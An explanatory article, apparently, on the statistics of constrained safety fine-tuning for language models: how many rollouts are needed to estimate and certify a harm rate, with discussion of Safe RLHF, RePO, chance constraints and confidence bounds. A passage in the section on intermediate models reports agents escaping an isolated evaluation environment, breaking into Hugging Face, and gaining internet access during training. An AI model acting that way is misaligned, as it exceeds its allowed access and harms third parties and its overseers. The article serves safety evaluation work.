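# How many sampled rollouts it takes to enforce a safety constraint in fine-tuning

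## Fine-tuning under a safety limit that can only be sampled

Developers fine-tune a language model by training it further after its initial training on large amounts of text, often to make its answers more useful. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the model writes an answer, a scoring rule gives it a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training for usefulness alone can make a model more dangerous, because a complete answer to someone who asks how to commit fraud is, in a narrow sense, useful. Constrained fine-tuning therefore scores usefulness and harm separately, maximising the first while keeping the second below a fixed limit. Developers can't calculate the harm score directly from the model's parameters, so they have to estimate it by sampling answers and scoring them. The number of samples they need depends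 on what they want to claim about the model.

### The constrained problem

A prompt x is the text the model receives. The policy π gives the probability π(y | x) that the model produces response y to prompt x. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy or, for a model that works through a task in many steps, one whole episode. The reward r(x, y) scores how helpful a rollout is, and the cost c(x, y) scores how harmful it is. The limit d is the largest expected cost the constraint allows.

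Suppose a company wants to fine-tune an assistant for helpfulness while ensuring that at most 1% of its responses are harmful. If a harmful response has a cost of 1 and any other response has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the harmful-response rate, and the limit is d = 0.01. This rate depends on the distribution of prompts D, which could be the mix that real users send.

In symbols, the company wants to

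maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

where x comes from D, y comes from π(· | x), and π₀ is the model before fine-tuning. The middle term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over prompts and over responses from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows when π favours responses that π₀ would rarely write. The coefficient β sets the price of that drift. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the usual reason for paying it: the reward often comes from an imperfect learned model, and a policy that strays too far ends up optimising the imperfections.

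*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) states the same problem with the limit at zero. The two versions are equivalent, because subtracting d from every cost moves the limit from d to zero. In the running example, a harmful response would then cost 0.99 and a harmless one −0.01. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) still uses this formulation, but with several constraints at once and with the signs reversed, so that safety scores must stay above a threshold.

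### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the constrained form to language models. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning maximises the reward model's score. When annotators give one overall preference, each has to decide privately how much harm a helpful answer may do. Dai and colleagues instead had annotators mark a question and answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and animal abuse, and then rank responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single combined preference.

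Dai and colleagues used the two sets of rankings to train a reward model and a cost model. Both follow the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that one response beats another is σ(difference of their scores), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Because the formula uses only differences, adding ten to every score would change nothing. This doesn't matter for the reward, but a limit on the cost is meaningless until the cost has a zero point. They used the safety labels to set one, assigning cost zero to an imagined response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and training the cost model to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below.

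They originally wanted every response the model could give to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they constrained the average cost instead. They write this constraint as E[C] + d ≤ 0, which differs from the notation above and makes −d the limit. They set that limit to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two. These numbers are on the cost model's own scale, so an average score of −3 does not correspond to a particular harm rate. A developer who wants the 1% limit has to convert each score, or each human verdict, into a 0 or a 1 before averaging.

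Safe RLHF trains the model with a Lagrangian method, which puts an adjustable weight on the cost. Annotators judged 53.08% of the responses to the evaluation prompts harmful for the starting model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca-7B, and 2.45% after three rounds of training. The final model would still fail a 1% limit on those prompts. Its rate was also measured only after training, and Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that Safe RLHF comes with no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint.

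### From one response to a whole episode

The general form of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Dai and colleagues took over from earlier work on safe reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward and a cost for each step, and a discount factor γ that makes later steps count for less. The constraint applies to the accumulated cost:

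E[c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …] ≤ d.

The cost may have a discount factor and a horizon of its own, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

A single-turn response is the one-step case. The state is the prompt and the action is the entire response, which ends the episode, so the sum has one term. Chittepu and colleagues observe that RLHF for language models has traditionally used this version. Peng and colleagues describe the same response token by token. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the episode stops at an end marker or a maximum length. If the cost is assigned only at the last token and there is no discounting, both descriptions give the same expected cost.

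*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on software-engineering agents, defines the state as the prompt plus the history of tool calls and their outputs, and each action as a response that calls another tool. Agents may therefore cause harm through a sequence of steps that look innocent individually, which is why *Agent MechSuits* (2026) argues for judging safety over the full trajectory. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) does this with two evaluators, one scoring the complete trajectory for safety and the other for helpfulness.

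For an agent, a rollout is a whole episode, so fifty tool calls may yield just one safety measurement. A 1% limit on harm is also stricter per episode than per step. If each of fifty steps carried an independent 1% chance of harm, about 39% of episodes would be harmful. Keeping harmful episodes to 1% would require a chance of roughly 0.02% per step.

Some formulations have no last step. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) use an infinite horizon with discounting, because people may keep talking to a model. They score harmlessness between 0 and 1 at each step and require the discounted total to be at least b. If the cost at each step is one minus this score, the discounted total cost must be at most d = 1/(1 − γ) − b. With γ = 0.99, that total can range from 0 to 100, so a limit of 0.01 would mean something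 very different here from what it means for the assistant.

### Why the expected cost needs fresh samples

Written out for single responses, the expected cost is

J(π) = Σₓ D(x) Σᵧ π(y | x) c(x, y).

For any one prompt and response, the model gives the response's probability and the cost model gives its cost. But the inner sum can't be computed directly, because it runs over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^450 responses that are 100 tokens long. There is also no formula that shortens the sum, since the cost comes from a neural network or a human judgment. The outer sum usually can't be computed either, because the developer has only a collection of prompts and doesn't know the distribution they came from.

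The expected cost can only be estimated by sampling prompts and responses and averaging the responses' costs. This estimate is unbiased but noisy. Dai and colleagues drew two responses to each of 16 prompts per device in a training batch, or 32 rollouts per device. If the assistant's true harm rate is 1%, the probability that 32 independent responses contain nothing harmful is 72%, and at a true rate of 2% it is still 52%. A batch of 32 with no harmful responses therefore hardly distinguishes a model at a 1% limit from one at twice that limit.

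Pooling batches would help if the policy stayed fixed, but the sum depends on π, which changes with every update. If 80 of 10,000 rollouts from yesterday's checkpoint were harmful, that is good evidence that its harm rate was near 0.8%, but weaker evidence about today's checkpoint, which several hundred updates have made more willing to answer. The algorithm of Peng and colleagues therefore draws new responses from the current policy at every step. Dai and colleagues smoothed the noise with a moving average of the cost model's outputs during training, which mixes the current policy's costs with those of earlier policies.

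Old rollouts can still be used if each is weighted by π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x). The weighted average is then correct in expectation for the new policy, provided the old policy gave some probability to every response the new one could produce. The weight for a response is a product over its tokens, so small changes compound. If 200 tokens each become 1% more likely, the weight is about 7.3. A few rollouts can therefore dominate the estimate. Safe RLHF's training algorithm uses such ratios token by token and clips them to between 0.9 and 1.1, which limits the weights but makes the estimate inexact.

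The difficulty is specific to constraints that depend on what the model writes. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, instead measure safety by the probability that a model assigns to 5,000 stored safe responses. They can reuse these responses for every version of the model by recomputing the probabilities. They acknowledge that small random batches of stored data still add enough noise to cause violations. Their measure also doesn't show how often the company's assistant will produce something harmful when it writes its own responses.

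### Sample complexity and its notation

The accuracy ε is how far a sampled result may miss its target, and the failure probability δ is how often the procedure may miss by more than ε. Chittepu and colleagues use δ in this sense when they require an algorithm to return a model that meets its constraint with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of its data.

The sample complexity is the number of samples, as a function of ε and δ, that suffices to reach accuracy ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A lower bound is a number of samples that any method needs. For the assistant, one might choose ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.05, which would mean claiming with probability at least 95% that the harm rate is at most 1.2%. The 1% limit d applies to the responses of one model, while the 5% applies to repetitions of the entire procedure with fresh samples, of which at most one in twenty should fail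 on average.

Theorists usually state sample complexity up to constants. A bound of O(1/ε²) means that the number of samples is at most C/ε² for some constant C and all small enough ε. Halving ε quadruples the bound. The notation Õ(1/ε²), read "soft O", also leaves out logarithmic factors such as log(1/δ). These grow slowly. When δ falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, log(1/δ) rises from 3.0 to 7.6.

Neither symbol gives a number of rollouts. The constant C may be 2 or two million, and it often contains quantities such as the largest possible cost or the length of an episode. A small limit d requires more rollouts, because ε must be small compared with d for the guarantee to be useful. An ε of 0.1 would be useless for a 1% limit. At ε = 0.002, the factor 1/ε² is already 250,000, before multiplying by C.

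### Prompts, rollouts, labels and steps

The word "sample" can refer to at least four things, and a bound on one of them may say little about the others.

Prompts and rollouts come apart as soon as the model answers the same prompt more than once. Suppose a developer draws m prompts and k responses to each. The variance of the average cost is

B/m + W/(mk),

where B measures how much the harm rate differs from prompt to prompt and W measures how much responses to the same prompt differ among themselves. A larger k shrinks only the W term. Imagine an assistant that always responds harmfully to 2% of prompts and never to the rest, so that its harm rate is double the limit. A test with 100 prompts and 100 responses to each has a 13% chance of including none of the bad prompts, and then all 10,000 rollouts come back clean. Ten thousand rollouts on as many different prompts would turn up about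 200 harmful ones.

The number of human labels needed is separate from the number of rollouts. In Safe RLHF, annotators saw three to six responses to each prompt, giving 3 to 15 pairs to compare. The cost model trained on those labels could then score any number of further rollouts without more human judgements. Liu and colleagues do not fit reward or cost models. Throughout training, people compare pairs of trajectories and judge whether single trajectories are harmful, so new rollouts keep requiring new labels. Liu and colleagues therefore state their convergence rates with policy updates, trajectory lengths and human queries as separate quantities.

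The number of optimisation steps is the count most likely to mislead, because many convergence theorems for training algorithms bound steps. With a constant of 1, a method that needs O(1/ε²) steps takes 10,000 updates at ε = 0.01. If each update needs an estimate of the constraint value accurate to ε, and each estimate takes O(1/ε²) rollouts, the total is O(1/ε⁴) rollouts, or 100 million if that constant is also 1. When a theorem assumes exact constraint values and gradients, its bound on steps does not bound the number of rollouts.

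## What it means for a model to satisfy the constraint

A developer who says that the assistant meets its 1% limit leaves four things unspecified. The limit may apply to the average cost, to the share of responses above some severity, or to each prompt separately. The model may have to stay at or below the limit, or only within ε of it. The claim may cover only the finished model or every version produced during training. It may also apply to training runs on average or to the one run that produced this model. Each choice changes the number of rollouts needed to support the claim.

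### Average cost, share of responses and single prompts

When each response has a cost of 0 or 1, a limit on the average cost is also a limit on the share of harmful responses. The two limits are no longer the same once the cost also measures how bad a response is. Suppose the company scores severity from 0 to 100 and limits the average to 1. It could instead set a chance constraint, which limits the share of responses above a chosen severity, such as 10.

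Entesari and Fazlyab use a cost with only two values to show that a model can meet a limit on average cost while a fraction α of its responses exceed a threshold τ. Each response costs slightly more than τ with probability α and nothing otherwise, so the average cost is slightly more than ατ and can meet any limit above ατ. In the company's case, if 9% of responses cost 11 and the rest cost 0, the average is 0.99, which meets the limit even though 9% of responses are above severity 10. The average limit still gives some protection, because when no cost is negative, Markov's inequality caps the share of responses above severity 10 at 1/10 and the share above severity 50 at 1/50.

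That protection disappears when costs can be negative, as they can in Safe RLHF, whose cost model scores harmless responses below zero. If 98% of responses score −1 and 2% score +40, the average cost is −0.18 and the model meets a limit of 0. If the harmless responses scored −2 instead, the other 2% could score +90 and the model would still pass, even though a refusal that scores −2 is no safer than one that scores −1.

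The choice also affects sampling noise. In the example with scores of −1 and +40, the average of 1,000 rollouts has a standard error of 0.18, as large as the model's distance from the limit. If the severe responses scored 400 instead of 40, that error would be about ten times larger. The standard error of the share of harmful responses would stay at 0.4 percentage points, because each response counts as 0 or 1 no matter how harmful it is.

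Peng and colleagues call the offsetting "safety compensation" and found it in trained models. They fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B using Safe RLHF with a limit of 0 on average cost. Its average cost on the test prompts was −6.92, but only 76.74% of its responses scored zero or less. The rest were harmful according to the cost model used in training. They also trained Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, with five random seeds. On one set, the starting model already met the average limit while nearly half its responses were unsafe. After Safe RLHF, about a third of the responses in a batch of 128 were still unsafe.

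Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), requires every response to have a cost of at most zero. It replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so harmless responses can't offset harmful ones. In each batch, the algorithm maximizes reward on harmless responses and reward minus a weighted cost on harmful ones. The weight can only rise, up to a cap. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO brought the share of safe responses to 91.46%. On Alpaca-7B it reached 96.08%, compared with 90.58% for the released Safe RLHF model. GPT-4o, used as a second judge on other prompts, was much stricter but ranked the methods the same way. For the Llama models, it rated 68.60% of RePO's responses safe, compared with 45.91% of Safe RLHF's. The learning rates of the two Llama runs also differed by a factor of 2.5, so the change of constraint may not explain the whole gap.

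RePO's models don't meet RePO's constraint, since 8.54% of the Llama model's responses still had a positive cost. Hardly any language model could meet it, because a model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, so harmful responses remain possible unless the sampling procedure blocks them. No number of clean rollouts can prove that the rate of harmful responses is exactly zero. Even if a developer trains towards a constraint on every response, a test can only support a claim about the share of responses that violate it.

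A milder requirement is that the harm rate stay below the limit on each prompt. The assistant from the earlier example that always fails on 2% of prompts would violate this requirement, even if it met a 5% limit on the overall rate. Testing each prompt requires many rollouts. If the harm rate on one prompt is 1%, a tester needs about 300 responses to that prompt for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. Testing 1,000 prompts this way takes 300,000 rollouts, and the next prompt a user sends may not be among the 1,000.

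*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) avoids those rollouts during training by constraining probabilities that can be computed directly. The model must assign a refusal at least a set probability on each harmful prompt and at most a set probability on each harmless one. Within those limits, training keeps the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model. An average constraint has one multiplier, the weight that training puts on the constraint. This paper's method uses one multiplier per training example, so examples that keep violating their limits gain weight while easy ones do not. An optional relaxation loosens individual limits and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the loosening.

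They compared individual constraints with an average constraint and with a fixed penalty on three tasks: refusing harmful requests, deciding whether to call a tool, and ranking search passages. On the refusal task, the constraint loss over the worst 5% of test examples averaged 0.09 with individual constraints and 0.31 with an average constraint. The corresponding losses were 9.4 and 18 on tool calling, and 2.4 and 120 on ranking. Tightening the average limit on the ranking task did not remove the large violations. The model with individual refusal constraints refused every unsafe test prompt and lost 5% of its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. With an average constraint, the model lost 9% at the same refusal rate.

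These results suggest that individual constraints carry over to new prompts, but they don't show how many training prompts are enough. The multipliers are tied to the training examples, and Hounie and colleagues put finite-sample bounds outside the scope of their work.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) also objects to constraints that limit only the share of violations. If 1% of responses may exceed severity 10, those responses may score 11 or 100. The paper instead compares whole cost distributions using first-order stochastic dominance, which requires the trained model to exceed each severity level no more often than a reference model does. This controls the worst responses as well as the moderately bad ones, but only relative to the reference. If half the reference model's responses are harmful, half the trained model's may be too.

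### A chance constraint in practice

Entesari and Fazlyab built a training method around a chance constraint. They wanted to fine-tune an already safety-trained model for a new task without making it less safe. For each stored pair of a prompt and a safe response, they measure the degradation

Δ = log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x),

where π₀ is the model before this fine-tuning. At most a share α = 5% of the pairs may degrade by more than τ = 0.1, which corresponds to a drop of about 10% in the probability of the stored response.

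Gradient methods can't use the violation count directly, because it stays constant as the model changes and then jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace each 0 or 1 in the count with a smoother upper bound. In their experiments, this bound is the ramp max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0) with β = 10. The ramp is never below the 0 or 1 it replaces, so if its average is at most 5%, at most 5% of the pairs violate the threshold.

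With these settings the ramp simplifies to 10 · max(Δ, 0), and the constraint becomes

average of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005.

This constrains the average of the positive part, a quantity much like the one RePO penalises. Gains on some pairs can't offset losses on others, and large losses count for more than small ones. This constraint is far stricter than the chance constraint. If every pair degraded by 0.01, all would be well below the threshold of 0.1, but the ramp's average would be 10%, twice what the constraint allows.

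Let g be the ramp's average minus α, so that the constraint is g ≤ 0, and let L be the loss on the new task. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction −∇L. Entesari and Fazlyab choose the closest direction v that satisfies ∇g · v ≤ −κg, where κ is a positive constant. The solution is

v = −∇L − λ∇g, with λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖²).

If the ordinary step already satisfies the condition, λ is zero and the step is unchanged. Otherwise, the correction removes just enough of the movement towards violation to satisfy it. κ is set to one divided by the learning rate. To a first approximation, this lets a plain gradient step use up all the remaining room below the limit but not exceed it, and requires a model already over the limit to return in one step.

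A model that starts within the constraint stays there if it follows v continuously and if g and ∇g are exact. In practice, training takes finite steps and estimates both quantities from batches of ten stored pairs. If 10% of all pairs exceed the threshold, twice the allowed share, a batch of ten contains none of them 35% of the time. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer ρ > 0 to the estimate of g, so that the training target is below the limit. They don't derive how large ρ must be for a given batch size and failure probability, so the buffer makes violations rarer without bounding how often they occur.

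They tested the method on three models and three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, and solving school mathematics problems. They first safety-trained each model on 5,000 stored pairs, which later served as the constraint set. They then fine-tuned it on a task dataset, half of which was harmful prompts and responses. Afterwards, each model answered 700 harmful prompts it had not seen, and a classifier flagged the harmful responses. The table gives the flagged share, averaged over three seeds, for sentiment, news and mathematics in that order.

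| Model | After safety training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6%, 54.5%, 63.7% | 34.0%, 34.0%, 36.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 67.0%, 67.2%, 68.1% | 53.9%, 53.6%, 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0%, 91.5%, 89.4% | 77.6%, 78.5%, 79.4% |

The constrained models were almost exactly as harmful as before fine-tuning. On the sentiment task, their accuracy was within three percentage points of that of ordinarily fine-tuned models. The gap was larger in mathematics, where the smaller Qwen model solved 26.7% of the problems, compared with 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained with two other methods had similar harm rates but solved only about 14%. Each training step took about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

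Because the constraint uses stored responses, fresh rollouts are used only in the final test. Several results suggest that the likelihood of those stored responses predicts the harm rate poorly. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied α from 1% to 20% on the smaller Qwen model, the harm rate stayed between 30% and 32% and showed no trend. Safety training on the stored pairs had raised the harm rate from 43.4% to 54.6% for the larger Qwen model and from 55.3% to 78.6% for the Llama model.

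The clearest case is an experiment that began from a safer version of the smaller Qwen model. Its harm rate was 20.4%, and constrained fine-tuning raised it to between 34.7% and 37.8%, depending on the task. Entesari and Fazlyab attribute this partly to the likelihood measure and partly to settings they had tuned for a different starting model. They propose scoring the model's own responses in future work. That would bring the constraint closer to the harm rate the company cares about, but every update would need new rollouts.

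### At the limit or within ε of it

Strict feasibility requires the returned model to stay within the limit, while relaxed feasibility lets it exceed the limit by up to ε. With ε = 0.002, as chosen earlier, that could mean up to 2,000 more harmful responses per million than the limit allows.

A developer can get a strict result from a relaxed method by training against a limit of 0.8%, so that an error of 0.2 percentage points still leaves the model at 1%. This works only if a useful model with a harm rate of 0.8% exists, and it generally raises the number of samples that training needs. Demonstrating strict feasibility through testing also requires a model with some margin below 1%. A model at exactly 1% meets the strict limit, but telling it apart from a model at 1.01% takes more than two million rollouts.

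### The final model or every model along the way

An assistant might have a harm rate of 0.5% at the start of fine-tuning, 4% halfway through and 0.8% at the end. It meets the 1% limit if only the final model has to, but not if every intermediate model has to as well.

The second requirement takes many more rollouts. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates and the company wants 95% confidence that no version exceeded the limit. Rollouts from one version are weak evidence about the next, so each version needs its own test. The simplest way to keep the total failure probability at 5% is to allow each test a failure probability of 0.005%. If the number of rollouts a test needs grows in proportion to log(1/δ), where δ is its allowed failure probability, each of the 1,000 tests needs about 3.3 times as many rollouts as a single test at 5%, and the total is about 3,300 times as large. Methods designed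 to keep every model safe try to avoid needing so many rollouts by limiting how much each update can change the model.

Harm during training may not matter much for a chatbot whose responses stay inside a laboratory, because nobody acts on them. It matters when rollouts can act on real systems. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents in its internal cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It also reported that agents in training runs had gained internet access in May. In such a setting, measuring the harm rate can itself cause harm. If an agent causes harm in 1% of episodes, testing it on 10,000 real episodes would produce about 100 harmful ones.

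Entesari and Fazlyab designed their correction to keep the model within its constraint at every step, whereas a Lagrangian method reacts after a violation. In their tests on the smaller Qwen model, the harm rate was 30.3% with their correction and 38.0% with the Lagrangian method on mathematics, 32.4% and 34.6% on news, and 31.7% and 31.1% on sentiment. These rates were measured after training, so they don't show which method was safer during training.

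### The average run or this run

Training is random because prompts, responses and batches differ from run to run. Suppose nine runs in ten produce an assistant with a harm rate of 0.5%, and the tenth produces one with a rate of 5%. The average over runs is 0.95%, so the procedure meets a 1% limit in expectation. Good runs offset bad ones in this average, just as harmless responses offset severe ones in an average over responses. A company that trains once still has a 10% chance of getting a model with a harm rate five times the limit.

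A high-probability guarantee instead limits how often a run may fail. A guarantee in expectation can be converted into one, but this takes many more samples. By Markov's inequality, if the average excess over the limit is at most 0.05ε, counting runs below the limit as zero, then at most 5% of runs exceed the limit by more than ε. When the number of samples grows as 1/ε², reducing the target from ε to 0.05ε takes 400 times as many. With a direct proof, the number of samples often increases only by a factor of log(1/δ), which is about 3 when the allowed failure probability δ is 0.05.

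Chittepu and colleagues give a direct guarantee. Their algorithm tests the trained model on held-out prompts and returns either the model or the message "No Solution Found", which counts as safe. They prove, under assumptions about the test data, that the algorithm returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ. To check this, they ran the procedure 30 times with δ = 0.1 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and no run returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent runs would all succeed about 4% of the time, so the result narrowly supports the claim. The runs were also not fully independent, because their training sets were resampled from the same data.

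The guarantee covers all runs of the procedure, including those that return no model. Suppose every model that training produces exceeds the limit. A test with δ = 0.05 may still pass up to 5% of them, and every model the company receives would then be unsafe. The guarantee would still hold, because at least 95% of runs would return no model. The probability that a returned model is unsafe depends on how often training produces safe models, as well as on δ.

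## Rollouts needed to check one finished model

Suppose the company has finished training an assistant and will not change its parameters again. It draws n prompts from D, samples one response to each, and gives every response a cost between 0 and 1. Because the company fixed the model before drawing the first test rollout, the costs are independent, and their average p̂ is an unbiased estimate of the model's expected cost p. If the company instead used rollouts that had helped it choose the model, p̂ would tend to be too low.

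The company accepts the model if p̂ ≤ d − Δ, where Δ is a safety margin. An unsafe model can pass only if its sample average p̂ falls at least Δ below its true expected cost. The test uses enough rollouts if the probability of this is at most δ.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Markov's inequality, applied to an exponential of the error, gives for any s > 0

P(p − p̂ ≥ Δ) ≤ e^(−snΔ) · (E[e^(s(p − Z))])ⁿ,

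where Z is the cost of one rollout. When Z lies between 0 and 1, the expectation on the right is at most e^(s²/8), whatever the distribution of Z. Choosing s = 4Δ makes the whole bound as small as possible and leaves e^(−2nΔ²). Setting that equal to δ gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²).

With a 1% limit, a margin of 0.5 percentage points and δ = 0.05, the company needs about 59,900 rollouts. The formula does not include the limit, so the company would need as many to tell a harm rate of 50% from one of 49.5%. If costs range over an interval of width R instead of 1, the number of rollouts is multiplied by R².

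### Bernstein's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible cost, which is 0 half the time and 1 half the time and has variance 1/4. A harm rate of 1% is much less noisy. The variance of a 0-or-1 cost is p(1 − p), or 0.0099 here, about 25 times smaller. Bernstein's inequality makes use of the variance σ²:

P(p − p̂ ≥ Δ) ≤ exp(−nΔ² / (2σ² + 2Δ/3)),

which leads to

n = ln(1/δ) · (2σ²/Δ² + 2/(3Δ)).

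For the assistant, the two terms in the bracket are 792 and 133, and the test needs about 2,800 rollouts. With σ² = 1/4, the first term alone would give Hoeffding's count. The second term accounts for the possibility of an unusually large cost and makes the reduction in rollouts slightly smaller.

The company doesn't have to estimate the variance first. A cost between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so a cost with mean p has a variance of at most p(1 − p), even when costs are graded. A model further above the limit has a larger variance, but its sample average also has to fall further below its true mean for the model to pass, and the second effect is stronger. The 2,800 rollouts are therefore enough for every model at or above 1%. At a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the counts rise to about 61,000 with Bernstein's bound and 1.5 million with Hoeffding's.

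### Counting harmful responses exactly

When every cost is 0 or 1, the number of harmful responses K follows a binomial distribution, so the company can calculate the chance of a lucky pass directly. The Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact upper bound on the harm rate, is the rate at which K or fewer harmful responses would occur with probability δ. The model passes if this bound is at most d.

The table shows the smallest tests that support a 1% limit at 95% confidence. The last column gives the chance that a model with a true harm rate of 0.5% passes.

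| Harmful responses allowed | Rollouts | Chance that a 0.5% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |
| 22 | 3,137 | 95% |

Five harmful responses in 1,049 is just under 0.5%, so the exact calculation needs well under half as many rollouts as Bernstein's inequality to support the same claim. Bernstein's inequality is useful for graded costs, where K does not follow a binomial distribution.

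The first row is the zero-failure rule. A model whose harm rate equals the limit d produces n clean responses in a row with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. This probability falls to δ at about n = ln(1/δ)/d, or 3/d for 95% confidence. Showing at that confidence that the harm rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean rollouts, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. The count grows as 1/d rather than 1/d² because the margin here is the entire limit, d.

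A zero-failure test is short, but it rejects most models that are only moderately safe. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model needs a harm rate of about a sixtieth of the limit. The company has to decide before testing how many harmful responses it will allow. Suppose it plans a zero-failure test of 2,995 rollouts, sees one harmful response, and extends the test to 4,742 rollouts, the number needed if it had allowed one harmful response from the start. Under this procedure, a model at the 0.1% limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

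Developers already run such direct tests on a large scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations and having a candidate model write a new next response. OpenAI does not expect these tests to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million sampled conversations.

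*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misaligned behaviour. By the zero-failure rule, 100,000 clean conversations would support a rate below that threshold. To compare forecasts for behaviours with few or no observed cases, Williams and colleagues estimate the rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of observed cases and N is the number of conversations. This avoids dividing by zero, but it is not a safety bound. After 100,000 clean conversations it gives 0.0005%, a sixth of the 95% upper bound.

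### When a Student t bound is unsafe

Chittepu and colleagues use a different bound in their safety test. They add t · s/√n to the average cost, where s is the standard deviation of the observed costs and t comes from Student's t distribution. Their theorem assumes normally distributed cost estimates. They argue that averages are close enough to normal in large samples, and name Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative when costs are bounded.

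The t test may need a very large sample when harms are rare. If no response in the test is harmful, s and the upper bound are both zero, so two harmless rollouts would be enough to pass any positive limit. With 300 rollouts and a 1% limit, the test accepts a model if at most one response is harmful, and a model exactly at the limit passes 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 4,000 rollouts, the number Chittepu and colleagues reserved for the safety test in one experiment, such a model would pass about 6% of the time.

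The error can be far worse when costs have no upper bound. An agent might save a customer $1 in nearly every episode but lose $20,000 in one episode out of 10,000, for an average loss of about $1 per episode. A test of 4,000 episodes has a 67% chance of including none of the large losses, in which case it would show a steady saving with almost no variation. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities wouldn't help unless the company could state the largest possible loss and include it in the calculation.

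### The inverse-square law

A cleverer test could improve the constants in these formulas, but not the dependence on the margin. Consider two models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, and suppose a test must reject the first and accept the second, each with probability at least 1 − δ. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, a standard result in statistics, the two error probabilities of any test add up to at least ½e^(−n·KL). Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' costs on a single rollout. It follows that

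n ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / KL.

When the two rates are close, KL is approximately Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is now the difference between them. The minimum number of rollouts is then about 2σ² ln(1/(4δ))/Δ², which has the same form as the main term in Bernstein's count. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, KL is 0.00155, so every test needs at least 1,040 rollouts. The test in the last row of the table meets both requirements with 3,137 rollouts, about three times the minimum.

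Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of rollouts needed, whichever bound the company uses. A rarer harm has a smaller variance, but a tighter limit usually comes with a smaller margin. If the margin stays at half the limit, moving from a 1% limit to a 0.1% limit takes about ten times as many rollouts.

### Many responses to few prompts

All these counts assume a new prompt for every rollout. With n prompts and k responses to each, the variance of the average again has a between-prompt part, B/n, and a within-prompt part, W/(nk). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses this split to decide how often to repeat a question. Once W/k is much smaller than B, more responses per prompt barely reduce the error.

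Suppose 2% of prompts make the assistant fail half the time and the rest never make it fail. The harm rate is 1%, B is 0.0049 and W is 0.005. Even infinitely many responses to each prompt could only halve the variance. To keep a valid guarantee, the company can treat each prompt's average cost as a single observation, with variance B + W/k, and apply Bernstein's inequality to the n prompts. With one response per prompt, it needs about 2,800 prompts and 2,800 rollouts. With ten, it needs about 1,700 prompts and 17,000 rollouts. Repeating prompts is worthwhile only if new ones are hard to produce, as they may be when each prompt is a hand-built environment for an agent.

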